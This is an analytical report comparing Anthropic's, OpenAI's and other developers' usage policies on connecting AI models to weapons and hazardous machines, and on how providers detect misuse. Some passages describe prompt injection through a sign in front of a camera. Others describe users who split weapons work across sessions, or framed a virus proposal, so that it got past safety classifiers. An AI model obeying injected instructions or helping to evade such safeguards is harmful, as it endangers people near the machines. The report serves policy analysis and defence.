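Few laws specify which machines an AI developer's customers may connect to a model. Developers mostly set these limits themselves in usage policies, the contract terms that list what customers may not do. A developer can enforce its policy without going to court by cutting off a customer's access, as OpenAI did with the owner of the voice-controlled rifle. Anthropic's rewritten policy took effect on 12 November 2026, and OpenAI's rewritten *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. Both companies ban weapons. For other machines that could hurt people, Anthropic sets fairly detailed technical conditions, while OpenAI relies on a general rule about high-stakes actions.

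Each policy mixes all three kinds of rule.

| Clause | What decides whether it applies | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: putting weapons on drones, vehicles or other unmanned platforms | What the machine carries | Actuator-based |
| Anthropic: systems "designed to deliver lethal or destructive force" | What the designer built the system to do | Intent-based |
| Anthropic: High-risk Physical Actions | What the hardware can do, mostly to people | Consequence-based, with hardware examples |
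| OpenAI: developing, procuring or using weapons | Whether the object is a weapon | Mostly actuator-based |
| OpenAI: high-stakes actions without human review | Whether the action materially affects someone's safety or rights | Consequence-based |
| OpenAI: national security, police and intelligence work without approval | What the customer wants the model for | Intent-based |

The labels are approximate because neither company defines "weapon". Everyone agrees that a rifle is a weapon, but people call a water cannon one mainly when it is used against people.

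### Anthropic's ban on weapons work

Under Anthropic's policy, customers may not use Claude, the company's family of models, to develop, produce, modify, design or test weapons, explosives or dangerous materials. The ban extends to other systems designed for lethal or destructive force, "including retrofitted hardware", so it would cover a crop sprayer that someone had rebuilt to attack people. Customers also may not develop or operate software for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". (Fire control here means aiming and firing a gun, and has nothing to do with hoses.)

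The software clause in Anthropic's usage policy deals with the control pipeline about as well as a written rule can. It forbids tracking code only when the code is for a weapon, so two customers could ask Claude for the same code and only one would break the policy.

Anthropic's earlier wording, in its June 2024 policy, banned weapons and other systems "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life", and ConductAtlas' *Provision record* shows the same phrase in a version from May 2026. That version also covered "weaponization and delivery processes", but a programmer who wrote only aiming software could have argued that the work was neither. The new clause makes that argument much harder.

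Anthropic has also dropped the word "human" from its description of lethal systems. This makes it easier to apply the policy to a drone built to blow up an empty building, which delivers destructive force but threatens no human life. It helps less with a device meant to hurt people without killing them, such as a pepper-spray launcher, which the policy now covers only if it counts as a "weapon". The change also raises the question of whether the policy covers machines that kill animals.

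The policy has become more permissive on sales. The 2024 text forbade using Claude to market or distribute weapons, while the 2026 text forbids acquiring, selling or transferring them illegally. A licensed gun shop that uses Claude to write an advertisement no longer seems to break the weapons section.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications, with new examples to show how the rules apply now that Claude does longer and more independent work. The company also drew on misuse it had seen over the past year, including in weapons development. According to IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), which relayed a report by The Verge, Anthropic had found several attempts to use Claude to develop guidance or control software for weapons. The software clause was therefore probably a response to what customers had tried to do.

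### Six kinds of dangerous machine

Anthropic allows Claude to be connected to other dangerous hardware under certain conditions. The 2024 policy did not address such hardware, because its seven high-risk categories concerned advice, decisions about people and automated journalism. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counts 11 areas for recommendations in the new version, plus six categories of "High-risk Physical Actions". The new version drops the journalism category. In 2025, Anthropic said its high-risk requirements were for consumer-facing uses, but the new physical-action requirements apply to anyone who connects Claude to this hardware, including a factory that never deals with consumers.

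The requirements apply when hardware acts on Claude's output without human approval and can do at least one of the things in the table.

| Category | Examples in the policy | Must the machine be able to injure someone? |
|---|---|---|
| Move through shared space | Steering a vehicle, boat, drone or mobile robot | No, it is enough that people may be present, or that it uses a road, waterway or airspace |
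| Apply force | Robot arms, presses, hoists, doors | Yes |
| Control hazardous energy or materials | Open flame, pressure systems, strong lasers, hazardous chemicals | Yes, on the most natural reading |
| Act on the human body | Giving a drug, moving an instrument inside tissue | No |
| Control safety systems | Triggering fire suppression, overriding an alarm | No, except that locks and barriers must be able to confine a person |
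| Run industrial processes | Plant equipment | Yes, but indirect harm such as food poisoning counts |

For three of the categories, Anthropic largely presumes the danger, much as the 2024 White House memorandum did for federal agencies. This makes the rule over-inclusive, because it covers even a small survey drone above an empty field, which is in airspace. The burden is modest, since the drone's owner only has to meet conditions that a careful operator would probably meet anyway.

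The entry on hazardous energy lists open flames, pressure systems, high-voltage circuits, lasers and the release of hazardous materials, then ends with the words "at levels capable of causing injury". Those words could apply to the whole list or only to hazardous materials. The first reading, which leaves out a gentle irrigation pump, makes more sense because the second would cover every pressurised pipe, including a great deal of harmless plumbing.

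### The human stop and the independent limits

For every High-risk Physical Action, a qualified individual must be able to observe the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or when the equipment loses its connection to Anthropic's services. A person does not have to approve each movement. The policy does not specify how many machines one person may watch or whether watching through a camera is enough.

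The safe state is easy to identify for a robot arm because it can usually just stop. It is much harder to identify for a water cannon that loses its connection while putting out a fire. Closing the valve protects anyone near the jet but lets the fire spread, and the policy gives no guidance on which danger matters more.

Anthropic also requires the equipment, or a controller independent of the model's output, to enforce any operating limits that keep the machine safe. Its examples include speed, force, reach, temperature, pressure, dose and operating area. For example, the water nozzle might have a mechanical valve that caps the pressure at a set value, whatever Claude requests.

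This limit is the best part of the policy. One reason is that it protects against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a sign in front of its camera. An attacker who takes control of the model this way cannot change a mechanical valve. The limit also works when the model makes a mistake. Machine designers take the same approach when they leave a recognition model out of a protective function.

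However, the policy contains no figures. It requires independent enforcement of "any operating limits" but does not say which limits a machine needs or how strict they must be. On a literal reading, a customer who sets the pressure limit too high still complies, and one who sets no limit at all may comply too. The policy says customers "should" assess what could go wrong, but uses the stronger "must" for the human stop. It also does not specify how reliable the valve has to be, whereas the ISO machinery standard gives a maximum rate of dangerous failures. The policy states that its requirements apply alongside machinery, vehicle and medical device law, so those laws may supply the missing numbers. Anthropic is also giving research laboratories and manufacturers a preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for AI agents that operate physical devices.

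### What Anthropic leaves out

The physical requirements do not apply in four cases. The first is consumer and household devices that stay within the manufacturer's safety limits, if the worst possible outcome is discomfort or inconvenience. The second is laboratory automation that handles harmless materials inside enclosed instruments, and the third is Claude monitoring equipment without controlling it. The fourth, which matters most for machines that aim, is plans, code, waypoints and commands that "a qualified person reviews before they are executed".

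Suppose an engineer asks Claude to write a program that aims a water nozzle, then reads the code and installs it. The nozzle runs for years without further input from Claude. Under the exclusion, the engineer needs neither a human stop nor an independent pressure limit, although the machine is as autonomous as one that Claude operates directly. A fair argument for the exclusion is that the engineer has taken responsibility for the program, ordinary machinery law still applies, and Anthropic would have trouble supervising every machine that runs code Claude wrote.

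The weakness of the exclusion for machines is that it says "reviews" without "meaningfully". An engineer who scrolls through 4,000 lines of generated code and clicks "accept" has arguably reviewed them. When Claude recommends a medical treatment or a loan decision, by contrast, the policy requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" the recommendation and to have the authority to change it.

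None of the exclusions affects the weapons ban, so an engineer who uses Claude to develop targeting software for a rifle violates it even if they carefully review the program.

### OpenAI's shorter rules

OpenAI covers weapons in one line, which bans "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE". CBRNE stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) had the same wording. The ban is broader than Anthropic's in one respect, because "procurement" is not limited to illegal purchases. Read literally, it covers a hunter who asks ChatGPT to compare two legal rifles, though OpenAI probably doesn't mean that.

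For other machines, the main rule in OpenAI's policy forbids automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. These include actions and decisions that "materially affect" a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. The policy lists areas "such as" critical infrastructure, medicine, employment and "product safety components", so other areas can count too. The previous version referred to high-stakes decisions, and the new one adds actions, transactions and other steps. That makes the rule easier to apply to a machine, since a nozzle that turns and sprays has acted, whether or not anybody would call it a decision.

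Human review could mean someone approves each action beforehand or someone checks a log the next morning. "Without human review" suggests approval beforehand, at least where the action cannot be undone. On that reading, OpenAI's rule is stricter than Anthropic's for the machines it covers, because Anthropic requires only a person who can step in. A water cannon that has to open within 15 seconds could meet Anthropic's condition fairly easily but might not meet OpenAI's.

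OpenAI's rule requiring human review in sensitive areas may discourage some safety features, because its list of those areas includes product safety components. Farming is not on the list, so a crop sprayer is not obviously covered. But if its maker adds a model that closes the valve when somebody walks into range, that model is a product safety component. The rule would then seem to require a person to review the decision to close the valve, which would delay an action that should happen at once. No sensible company would enforce the rule that way, but a developer has to rely on OpenAI being sensible. EU machinery law gives makers a similar reason to avoid adding AI that protects people.

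### How OpenAI changed its mind about categories

OpenAI started with a system much like licensing. According to the changelog in its policy, it added detailed case-by-case requirements in March 2021. In June 2022 it sorted applications into categories, with requirements for each. On 25 October 2022 it "moved to an outcomes-based approach" and let developers launch their products without waiting for approval. Two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their applications and relied on automated and manual monitoring.

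Checking every application in advance takes staff, and a developer can falsely describe a gun mount as a garden project. Monitoring lets OpenAI focus on what customers do. But it works better for text than for machines, because OpenAI can read a fraudulent email in its records but cannot see a rifle turning in somebody's garage. By February 2023, OpenAI was no longer relying on outcomes alone and was again giving specific guidance on industries it considered high-risk.

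OpenAI's 2023 policy listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples of activity with a high risk of physical harm. On 10 January 2024 OpenAI removed the reference to military use but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. The Intercept reported the removal two days later. In the 10 January changelog entry, OpenAI said only that it had made the policies clearer and provided more service-specific guidance.

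That was a substantial change, because a ban on military use and a ban on weapons cover different things. The old text barred an army from using the model to translate a maintenance manual. The new text allowed that, but barred both armies and hobbyists from using the model to aim a gun. In November 2026 OpenAI brought back advance approval, requiring customers to obtain it for national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses.

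### What other developers write

Kevin Klyman, a researcher at Stanford, collected the acceptable use policies of 30 AI developers in 2024 and found 127 distinct restrictions in them. If a customer switches to another developer's model, the new policy may therefore forbid a machine that the old one allowed.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* of December 2024 mainly covers content and decisions. It requires human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously harm people's rights, but has no clause on machinery. Google Cloud's general terms are much stricter. They bar "High Risk Activities", such as weaponry, air traffic control and life support, where the use or failure of a service could reasonably be expected to cause death, injury or damage. They would probably forbid a fire cannon that depended on a Google Cloud service, since a failure of the service could let a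 building burn.

Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4, a family of models it released for download in April 2025, forbids activities that risk death or bodily harm. Its list of these includes "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery". A tractor is heavy machinery, so a farmer who lets Llama drive one to pull a weed sprayer seems to break the policy, even if the tractor moves at walking pace in an empty field. The policy makes no exception for machines that have a speed limit or that a person can stop.

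The January 2025 policy of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was much shorter. It prohibited serious harm to human life, and the only weapons it named were biological, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction.

Chinese developers' licences for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, differ in which uses they forbid. DeepSeek's December 2024 licence for its V3 model forbade military use "in any way". A month later DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that does not restrict use. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, which does not restrict use either, and the French company Mistral has released many of its models under the same licence. Tencent's licence for Hunyuan-Large prohibits military purposes and high-stakes automated decisions, including those about safety components.

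| Terms | Weapons named? | Military use named? | Machinery or other hardware named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Yes | Only battlefield management and interference with bases | Yes, in six categories |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Yes | National security work needs approval | Safety components and critical infrastructure |
| Google's use policy, December 2024 | No | No | No |
| Google Cloud's general terms | Yes, as an example | No | Air traffic control, life support, nuclear facilities |
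| Meta's Llama 4 policy, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Heavy machinery, transport, critical infrastructure |
| xAI, January 2025 | Only weapons of mass destruction | No | No |
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| Tencent Hunyuan-Large | No | Yes | Safety components |
| MIT or Apache 2.0 (DeepSeek R1, Qwen3, many Mistral models) | No | No | No |

The military clause in DeepSeek's old licence restricted use according to who the user was. It barred an army from using V3 even to schedule dental appointments, but it did not cover a hobbyist who connected the model to a rifle.

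The permissive licences leave the matter entirely to the law. OpenAI did nearly the same with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, whose usage policy only required people to comply with applicable law. Whether OpenAI's terms forbid a motorised gun can therefore depend on which of its models the gun uses. The difference is understandable, since a company cannot cut off somebody who runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

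### The mount, clause by clause

The camera-guided mount shows how differently the two November policies work in practice. The table covers the case where the model directs the mount and nobody approves each shot.

| Use of the mount | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Water nozzle on a fire | Allowed with a human stop and independent limits | Allowed, probably with human review |
| Water jet on a crowd | Forbidden | Forbidden |
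| Herbicide sprayer on weeds | Allowed, with the same conditions if the chemical could injure someone | Allowed, but unclear whether it needs human review |
| Gun fired at people | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Gun used only to start avalanches | Forbidden | Forbidden without an exception |

Anthropic's weapons section does not apply to the water nozzle, because nobody designed it to deliver lethal or destructive force. The physical requirements do apply, because the mount triggers fire suppression, even if the jet is too weak to hurt anyone. If the same nozzle watered lettuces, those requirements would apply only if its pressure or movement could cause injury. This difference makes sense, because people may be relying on the fire nozzle to work.

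Anthropic's surveillance section raises a more surprising problem because it forbids tracking a person's location or movements without their consent. A careful owner would want the camera to detect people so that the valve can close, but passers-by will not have consented. The policy exempts anonymised analysis, which should cover a system that only detects that somebody is there, without identifying them or storing the images. A system that follows a particular person across the yard is less clearly exempt, even if it does so to keep the jet away from them.

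OpenAI's rule applies if opening the valve "materially" affects somebody's safety in a sensitive area. Fire protection is not on the list of sensitive areas, but the list is open-ended, and the nozzle may well be a safety component of the building. The owner would do best to assume the rule applies and ask OpenAI what kind of review it expects.

Anthropic's weapons section might not cover using the same jet on a crowd, since a water cannon is not clearly designed for lethal or destructive force. But other sections cover it by forbidding customers to facilitate any "act of violence or intimidation" against individuals or groups, or to use Claude in police applications that impair people's civil liberties. OpenAI also bans violence and intimidation, and police would need its approval for any use. Both policies work better here than a ban on guns would, because they also forbid acts, regardless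 of the hardware used. A police force would reply that lawful crowd control is not violence, but that defence is weaker under Anthropic's policy, because impairing civil liberties is enough to breach it.

The clause on hazardous energy and materials is more relevant to the sprayer than the weapons section, which bans "dangerous materials" alongside explosives. Concentrated herbicide is dangerous, but the sprayer uses it and does not develop or produce it. If the chemical could injure a bystander at the dose the nozzle delivers, the farmer needs a human stop and an independent limit on dose or operating area. If the tank holds harmless fertiliser, that clause does not apply. If Claude also drives the tractor, the conditions apply again because the tractor is moving where people may be present. OpenAI's policy gives the farmer much less guidance, since drifting herbicide can affect people's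 safety but spraying weeds is not obviously a sensitive area.

Several clauses in both policies forbid a gun fired at people, even if a human can stop it or reviews each shot. Anthropic's ban on integrating weapons onto unmanned platforms also covers a rifle mount like STS 3D's, as long as a fixed mount counts as a "platform". If it doesn't, the clause on targeting software still applies. The same reasoning covers the avalanche gun, because a howitzer is a weapon whatever the ski patrol uses it for. OpenAI can grant specific partners case-by-case exceptions for beneficial uses, and the avalanche gun is a good candidate for one. Anthropic's policy allows special terms for certain government customers, so the Forest Service might obtain them more easily than the ski area that fires the gun.

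### Cases the wording leaves open

Anthropic's policy may forbid customers to operate the remotely controlled towers that are replacing avalanche guns. These towers drop explosive charges onto slopes, and the policy's weapons section forbids customers to operate or deploy "explosive or improvised explosive devices". The section's heading, "Do Not Develop or Design Weapons", suggests that Anthropic had bombs in mind. A ski area could reasonably argue that the heading limits the clause to weapons, but a quarry owner or a demolition firm would need the same argument, because the policy makes no exception for any of them. OpenAI's ban is less likely to cover the towers because it covers explosives only as a type of weapon.

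Since Anthropic dropped the word "human" from the weapons section of its policy, it has been harder to tell whether that section forbids machines that kill animals. In Australia, conservationists use a machine called the Felixer, which recognises feral cats by their shape and the way they walk, and squirts poisonous gel onto their fur. The cats lick it off and die. Its designers certainly meant it to be lethal, so if a new version used Claude to tell cats from native animals, it might be a system "designed to deliver lethal or destructive force". It is unclear whether a dose of poison counts as "force", but the piston in a rat trap surely does. The 2024 wording of the weapons section would not have forbidden either device. Anthropic also forbids violence against animals, with no exception for pest control.

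Anthropic presented most of its changes as clarifications, so it probably did not intend to ban rat traps. It could make this clear by restoring the word "human" before the part about lethal force. Under OpenAI's text, the question is instead whether a trap is a weapon, which in ordinary English it usually isn't.

Growers and airports use automated lasers to scare birds away, and some of these are strong enough to damage a person's eyes. They fall fairly clearly under Anthropic's conditions for lasers above eye-safe levels, because they are not built to kill or destroy. The owner would need a way for a person to stop the laser and a fixed limit on where the beam can point. However, Anthropic also forbids "intimidation" of animals as well as people, and intimidating birds is the laser's only function. That clause is in a section on inciting violence and hateful behaviour, so nobody is likely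 to apply it to scaring birds. OpenAI's policy avoids this problem because its ban on intimidation appears under the heading "Protect people".

Drones that start prescribed burns are the hardest case. They drop small incendiary balls designed to burn undergrowth. Fire is destructive, but it is unclear whether dropping a ball that ignites later delivers "destructive force". If it does, Anthropic bans the drone. If it doesn't, the drone is only flying through airspace and controlling an open flame, and the operator can use Claude with a human stop and independent limits. Under OpenAI's policy, the burn crew would have to decide whether the balls are weapons and, if not, whether lighting a fire on a client's land is a high-stakes action in a sensitive area. It is almost certainly high-stakes, since a burn that gets out of control can destroy houses.

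The burn crew cannot take these questions to a regulator, because each company interprets its own policy. Rijo points out that Anthropic used to act if it learned that a customer had violated the policy, and now acts if it suspects a violation. A crew with a defensible reading of the policy could lose access in the middle of the burning season before anybody had decided whether that reading was right. Anthropic's revision also added warnings to its possible responses. A warning would suit a case like this much better, because the crew could explain what the drone drops and why. OpenAI lets customers appeal enforcement decisions, but an appeal takes time, and crews can burn safely only in certain weather.

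## Can an AI provider tell what its model is controlling?

An AI company can enforce its usage policy only against violations it notices. When a customer connects a model to a machine, the company sees what the customer's software sends, such as a question or a camera image, and the model's reply, but usually not the machine. If the software asks where the nearest person is standing and the model answers "on the left", the company cannot tell from that exchange whether a camera, a water nozzle or a rifle then turns left.

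### What reaches the provider

| What the provider receives | What it can show | Rule it can help enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and replies | The user's stated purpose, and names of products, places or targets | Intent-based, if the user is candid |
| Code and files | What a program does, and sometimes which parts it runs on | Actuator-based, if the files name the hardware |
| Camera images | Objects and people in the picture | Consequence-based, for harm to people in view |
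| Commands to a machine | How far something should turn or open | Consequence-based, if the provider knows what the machine is |
| Account details | Who pays, from which country, and links to other accounts | Intent-based, or a rule about types of user |

The provider usually does not know what hardware is attached, where it is, or who is nearby but outside the camera's view. A forward-facing camera rarely shows the machine it is mounted on. Actuator-based rules depend on the hardware, and consequence-based rules also depend on the place and the people, so a provider often has to judge the customer's purpose from text. It can ask what the machine is, but it has to take the customer's word unless somebody inspects the machine.

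The text can also be incomplete. Some customers use services that do not retain their conversations, which makes it hard to look for a pattern later. Resellers also send many people's requests through one account.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company looks for users who may be planning violence. Automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave, and trained staff then review the flagged material with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier activity. OpenAI uses human reviewers partly because the automated systems may miss intent. It bans users who break the rules, lets them appeal, and notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. This process is much less useful when a machine sends the same short question all day than when a person talks to ChatGPT about an attack.

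### What gave the weapons projects away

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes six cases in which people used Claude for work on conventional weapons. The table lists the users' identities as Anthropic assessed them.

| Users | What they asked for | Evidence of the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A group in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | A stated missile range above 2,000 km; questions about a failed rocket test |
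| Someone linked to a Chinese defence manufacturer | A specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system | The documents themselves |
| Russian freelance programmers | Software for a swarm of attack drones | "Person" as a type of target; Ukrainian combat footage; a strike point in Donetsk |
| A Chinese military-industrial researcher | Software for jamming radar and ranking air defences to suppress | A scenario with 12 targets in Taiwan; account data pointing to military research institutions |
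| A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Supplier searches, requests for quotes and tender documents | Briefings to the director about evading European trade controls |
| A Chinese defence intelligence writer | Research on microwave weapons and their suppliers | Briefings meant for senior party, military or security officials |

Anthropic banned the accounts in all six cases and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. It also launched new classifiers to detect work on weapons and powerful explosives. Classifiers are programs that sort requests and replies into allowed and forbidden.

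Most of the evidence in the table comes from words, place names and documents. Software that recognises objects and coordinates several drones could also help a rescue team search a forest. In the Russian case, the list of targets and the map made the purpose clear. Eight of the group's nine accounts contained only ordinary freelance work.

That case also shows that a provider can sometimes see hardware. The programmers used Claude Code, a version of Claude that works directly in a programmer's files, and their sessions showed them loading software onto real circuit boards. But the same type of board might control a farm drone, so without the text the provider could have learned little about what the boards were for.

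The procurement case was harder. Anthropic said each request seemed "individually mundane", and there is nothing odd about a company asking for a quote for a magnetometer. As with the catch-all rules in export law, the assessment depended on knowing who would use the goods and for what. The manager provided that evidence by having Claude write briefings about getting round the controls. A buyer who kept such plans out of the conversation would have been much harder to identify.

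Claude's safeguards blocked many of the Yemeni group's requests, but some got through, partly because the group spread its work over many sessions and no single session showed the whole project. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, but by the time of the ban the group had built simulation tools that ran without Claude.

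Anthropic caught these cases and chose to publish them, so they do not show what share of weapons work it detects. Outsiders cannot check the attributions because the company published its conclusions but not the conversations. The cases do show that a provider can find some of this work if it keeps records and someone reads multiple sessions together.

In a fraud case from the same report, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake profiles on dating apps, and at least 25,000 real users chatted with them in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and no single conversation showed that the studio was telling its customers the profiles were human. A camera-guided gun could be just as hard to recognise if its owner asked Claude only to find moving objects.

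### Biology research that could go either way

Anthropic also described five biology cases in which it could read what the users wrote. Even so, according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate, so it erred on the side of caution and shut the work down.

One request was for help with a grant application to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus more harmful. Such research can help scientists develop vaccines or help somebody make a weapon. A classifier blocked the request, and Anthropic investigated further because the application placed the work at a military research institute. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told Volz, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

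The other cases concerned bird flu, the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and two projects on venoms and toxins. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the classifiers on stronger models confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave limited help. In the smallpox-family case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it because the proposal focused on weakening a virus. The toxin projects also went ahead largely unhindered until Anthropic banned the accounts. One project aimed to find painkillers, but its collection of molecules included some that could paralyse.

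Anthropic said it was not claiming that the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names and countries. The formal reason for the bans in the two toxin projects was that the users were in places where Anthropic does not offer its services. The company could prove the users' location much more easily than their intent. A rule about location is a crude substitute for a rule about purpose, because it doesn't stop the same research in a permitted country and it shuts out harmless scientists. When Anthropic looked at 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

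The bans also had limited effect. The chikungunya request had come through a platform that served dozens of researchers. The platform's operator was using Claude again within days, and the virus research continued, with Claude helping to edit some of the results.

Blocking requests when in doubt is defensible if wrongly allowing one could contribute to an epidemic. A wrongly blocked scientist loses time or has to use another tool, which does real harm to medicine, but usually less than wrongly allowing a dangerous request. The same policy would be much harder to justify for software that aims a nozzle, because the worst case is far less severe and nearly all the users are harmless.

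### Drones in a simulator

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes how the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous abilities, had models write flight software for simulated drones. The team wanted to measure how much help Anthropic's models could give a weapons maker. Each model received a written task and a small simulated drone with a camera. It wrote the software, launched the drone and used the results to revise the software, with a fixed number of launches.

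In the main test, the drone began 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle that the testers had marked in the first image, and the software had to fly the drone into it. The nine settings varied the vehicle's movement, colours and surroundings. Each model had five trials of 12 launches in every setting, or 540 launches in all. In a second test, the drone had to release weights over a target, and the testers counted the flights in which the median miss was within five metres.

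| Task | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, high-visibility car | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Hit a car moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Hit the vehicle, all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Drop weights on a fixed mark | Nearly 100% | 92% | Nearly 100% | 83% | 92% |
| Drop weights on a weaving target in gusts | 28% | 4% | 7% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

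All the models are Anthropic's except Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released with open weights. No model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evasive or surrounded by decoys. In a third test, drones had to reach a destination while satellite positioning was unreliable. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 brought about a third of its flights to within five metres of the destination, and no model succeeded in the hardest setting.

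A simulator is easier than a battlefield in some ways, and its simple graphics make the results a poor guide to real strike rates. Anthropic argues that the results are better read as a minimum, because the models worked without the internet or a human partner. Both points are fair, so the ranking of the models is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

Each task has a peaceful counterpart. A drone that films a cyclist has to keep a moving object in view, and one that inspects a mine has to fly without satellite signals. Unlike the attack drone, the filming drone stays at a distance, so a reviewer who read the finished program could often tell them apart, but much of the earlier work would look similar. The dropping test is harder to distinguish from peaceful use. Anthropic chose five metres because it is roughly the lethal radius of a grenade, but a courier might choose the same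 distance to land a parcel in the right garden.

A classifier for weapons software therefore has to rely heavily on the context around the code, such as the description of the load or the target. Anthropic concedes that its new weapons classifiers will be imperfect because the engineering is dual-use, but argues that it is better to start with something and improve it. That is reasonable, as long as the company also measures how many delivery and farming firms it blocks by mistake.

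### Classifiers, bans and verified users

Anthropic trains its main classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what Claude may help with. One rule allows help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. The classifiers check both what the user sends and what Claude replies.

Classifiers work best when the subject of a conversation is a good clue to the user's purpose. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes one that Anthropic built with American government nuclear experts to distinguish questions about reactors from attempts to learn about weapons. The classifier was 96% accurate in tests, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic will nuke your attempt to use AI to build a nuke*.

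That figure does not measure how many innocent people a classifier would flag in practice, where dangerous requests are rare. Suppose that a million people ask harmless questions about nuclear science and 100 want help with a weapon. A classifier that catches 96 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the others will produce 10,096 alerts, and fewer than one in a hundred will concern a weapon. The company could block every flagged request, which would frustrate 10,000 people with harmless questions, or have staff check the requests first, which would require many staff.

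After a classifier or an investigator finds a violation, the company can warn the user, suspend the account or close it. Anthropic (2025) reported that it banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and received 35,000 appeals. For the second half, it reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals, so roughly 3% of appeals succeeded. The low rate could mean that the bans were accurate, or that appeals are hard to win. The totals cover every kind of violation and do not show how many users had connected Claude to a machine.

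The provider's remaining option is to find out more about the user. In May 2025, Anthropic was already exempting some users from certain classifier limits. After the biology cases, it concluded that it could safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users, which check both the person and the institution. A classifier alone, it wrote, "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the findings before publication, also wants to limit such tools to trusted researchers.

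Cybersecurity has the same difficulty, because people who defend a network need to know how somebody might break into it. In February 2026 OpenAI began offering verified access, so that security professionals who prove their identity have fewer requests blocked.

Verified access works like an export licence that depends on the buyer. It gives the provider someone to hold responsible and lets a vaccine laboratory do work that would be alarming from an anonymous account. But it only confirms who the user is, and a scientist at a genuine institute can still work on a weapon. The bird flu researcher had a credible institutional background. Verification also favours large organisations over independent researchers and small firms, which may have equally good reasons but less documentation. For machines, verification would be more useful if customers also had to show what the model controls, for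 example through an inspection by the insurer or the equipment's manufacturer.

### Judging the answer

Companies can also put less weight on who is asking and why. OpenAI used to train its models mainly to decide whether a request was harmful and then either answer fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how this failed with two requests for the same information about igniting a firework material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered in detail when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it sounded slightly more suspicious.

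With its replacement, safe-completions, OpenAI judges an answer by what it would help somebody do. During training, a model first learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. OpenAI then scores its answers for helpfulness and safety, each from 0 to 1, and multiplies the two scores to get the reward. For example, a very helpful answer that seriously violates the safety policy gets 0.9 × 0 = 0, and a safe, moderately helpful one gets 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The reward is therefore highest when the model is as helpful as it can be within the policy.

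The researchers compared o3 with GPT-5, which OpenAI trained in the new way, on about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT. GPT-5 answered safely more often, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On biological risks, 14.7% of them could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, so the new training cannot explain all of the difference between them. A better comparison used two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, against 87% for the old one, and judged the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The method seems to have made the model considerably more useful without making it less safe, though the improvement is more modest than the comparison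 of GPT-5 with o3 suggests.

The user's purpose still matters. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even information that it would give to others. It makes sense to treat a stated intention as good evidence without reading much into its absence.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models make these judgements. It used 115 sets of requests, each containing a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, along with rewordings of the ambiguous version. On average, the models answered all five wordings safely in only 53% of the sets. In another 25%, they answered some wordings safely and others unsafely. General answers, the compromise that safe-completions partly relies on, were unsafe 58% of the time, slightly more often than direct ones. When models helped with a safer task instead, only 19% of their answers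 were unsafe. The exact rates deserve some caution because the requests were artificial and another AI model graded the answers. Even so, the effect of rewording is a serious problem for any rule that has to treat similar customers alike.

Instructions for making a bomb are dangerous because of the information in them, but the consequences of a machine command such as "turn ten degrees left" depend on what turns. To apply a consequence-based rule to such a command, a provider has to know about the machine as well as the answer.

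### Checking what customers have built

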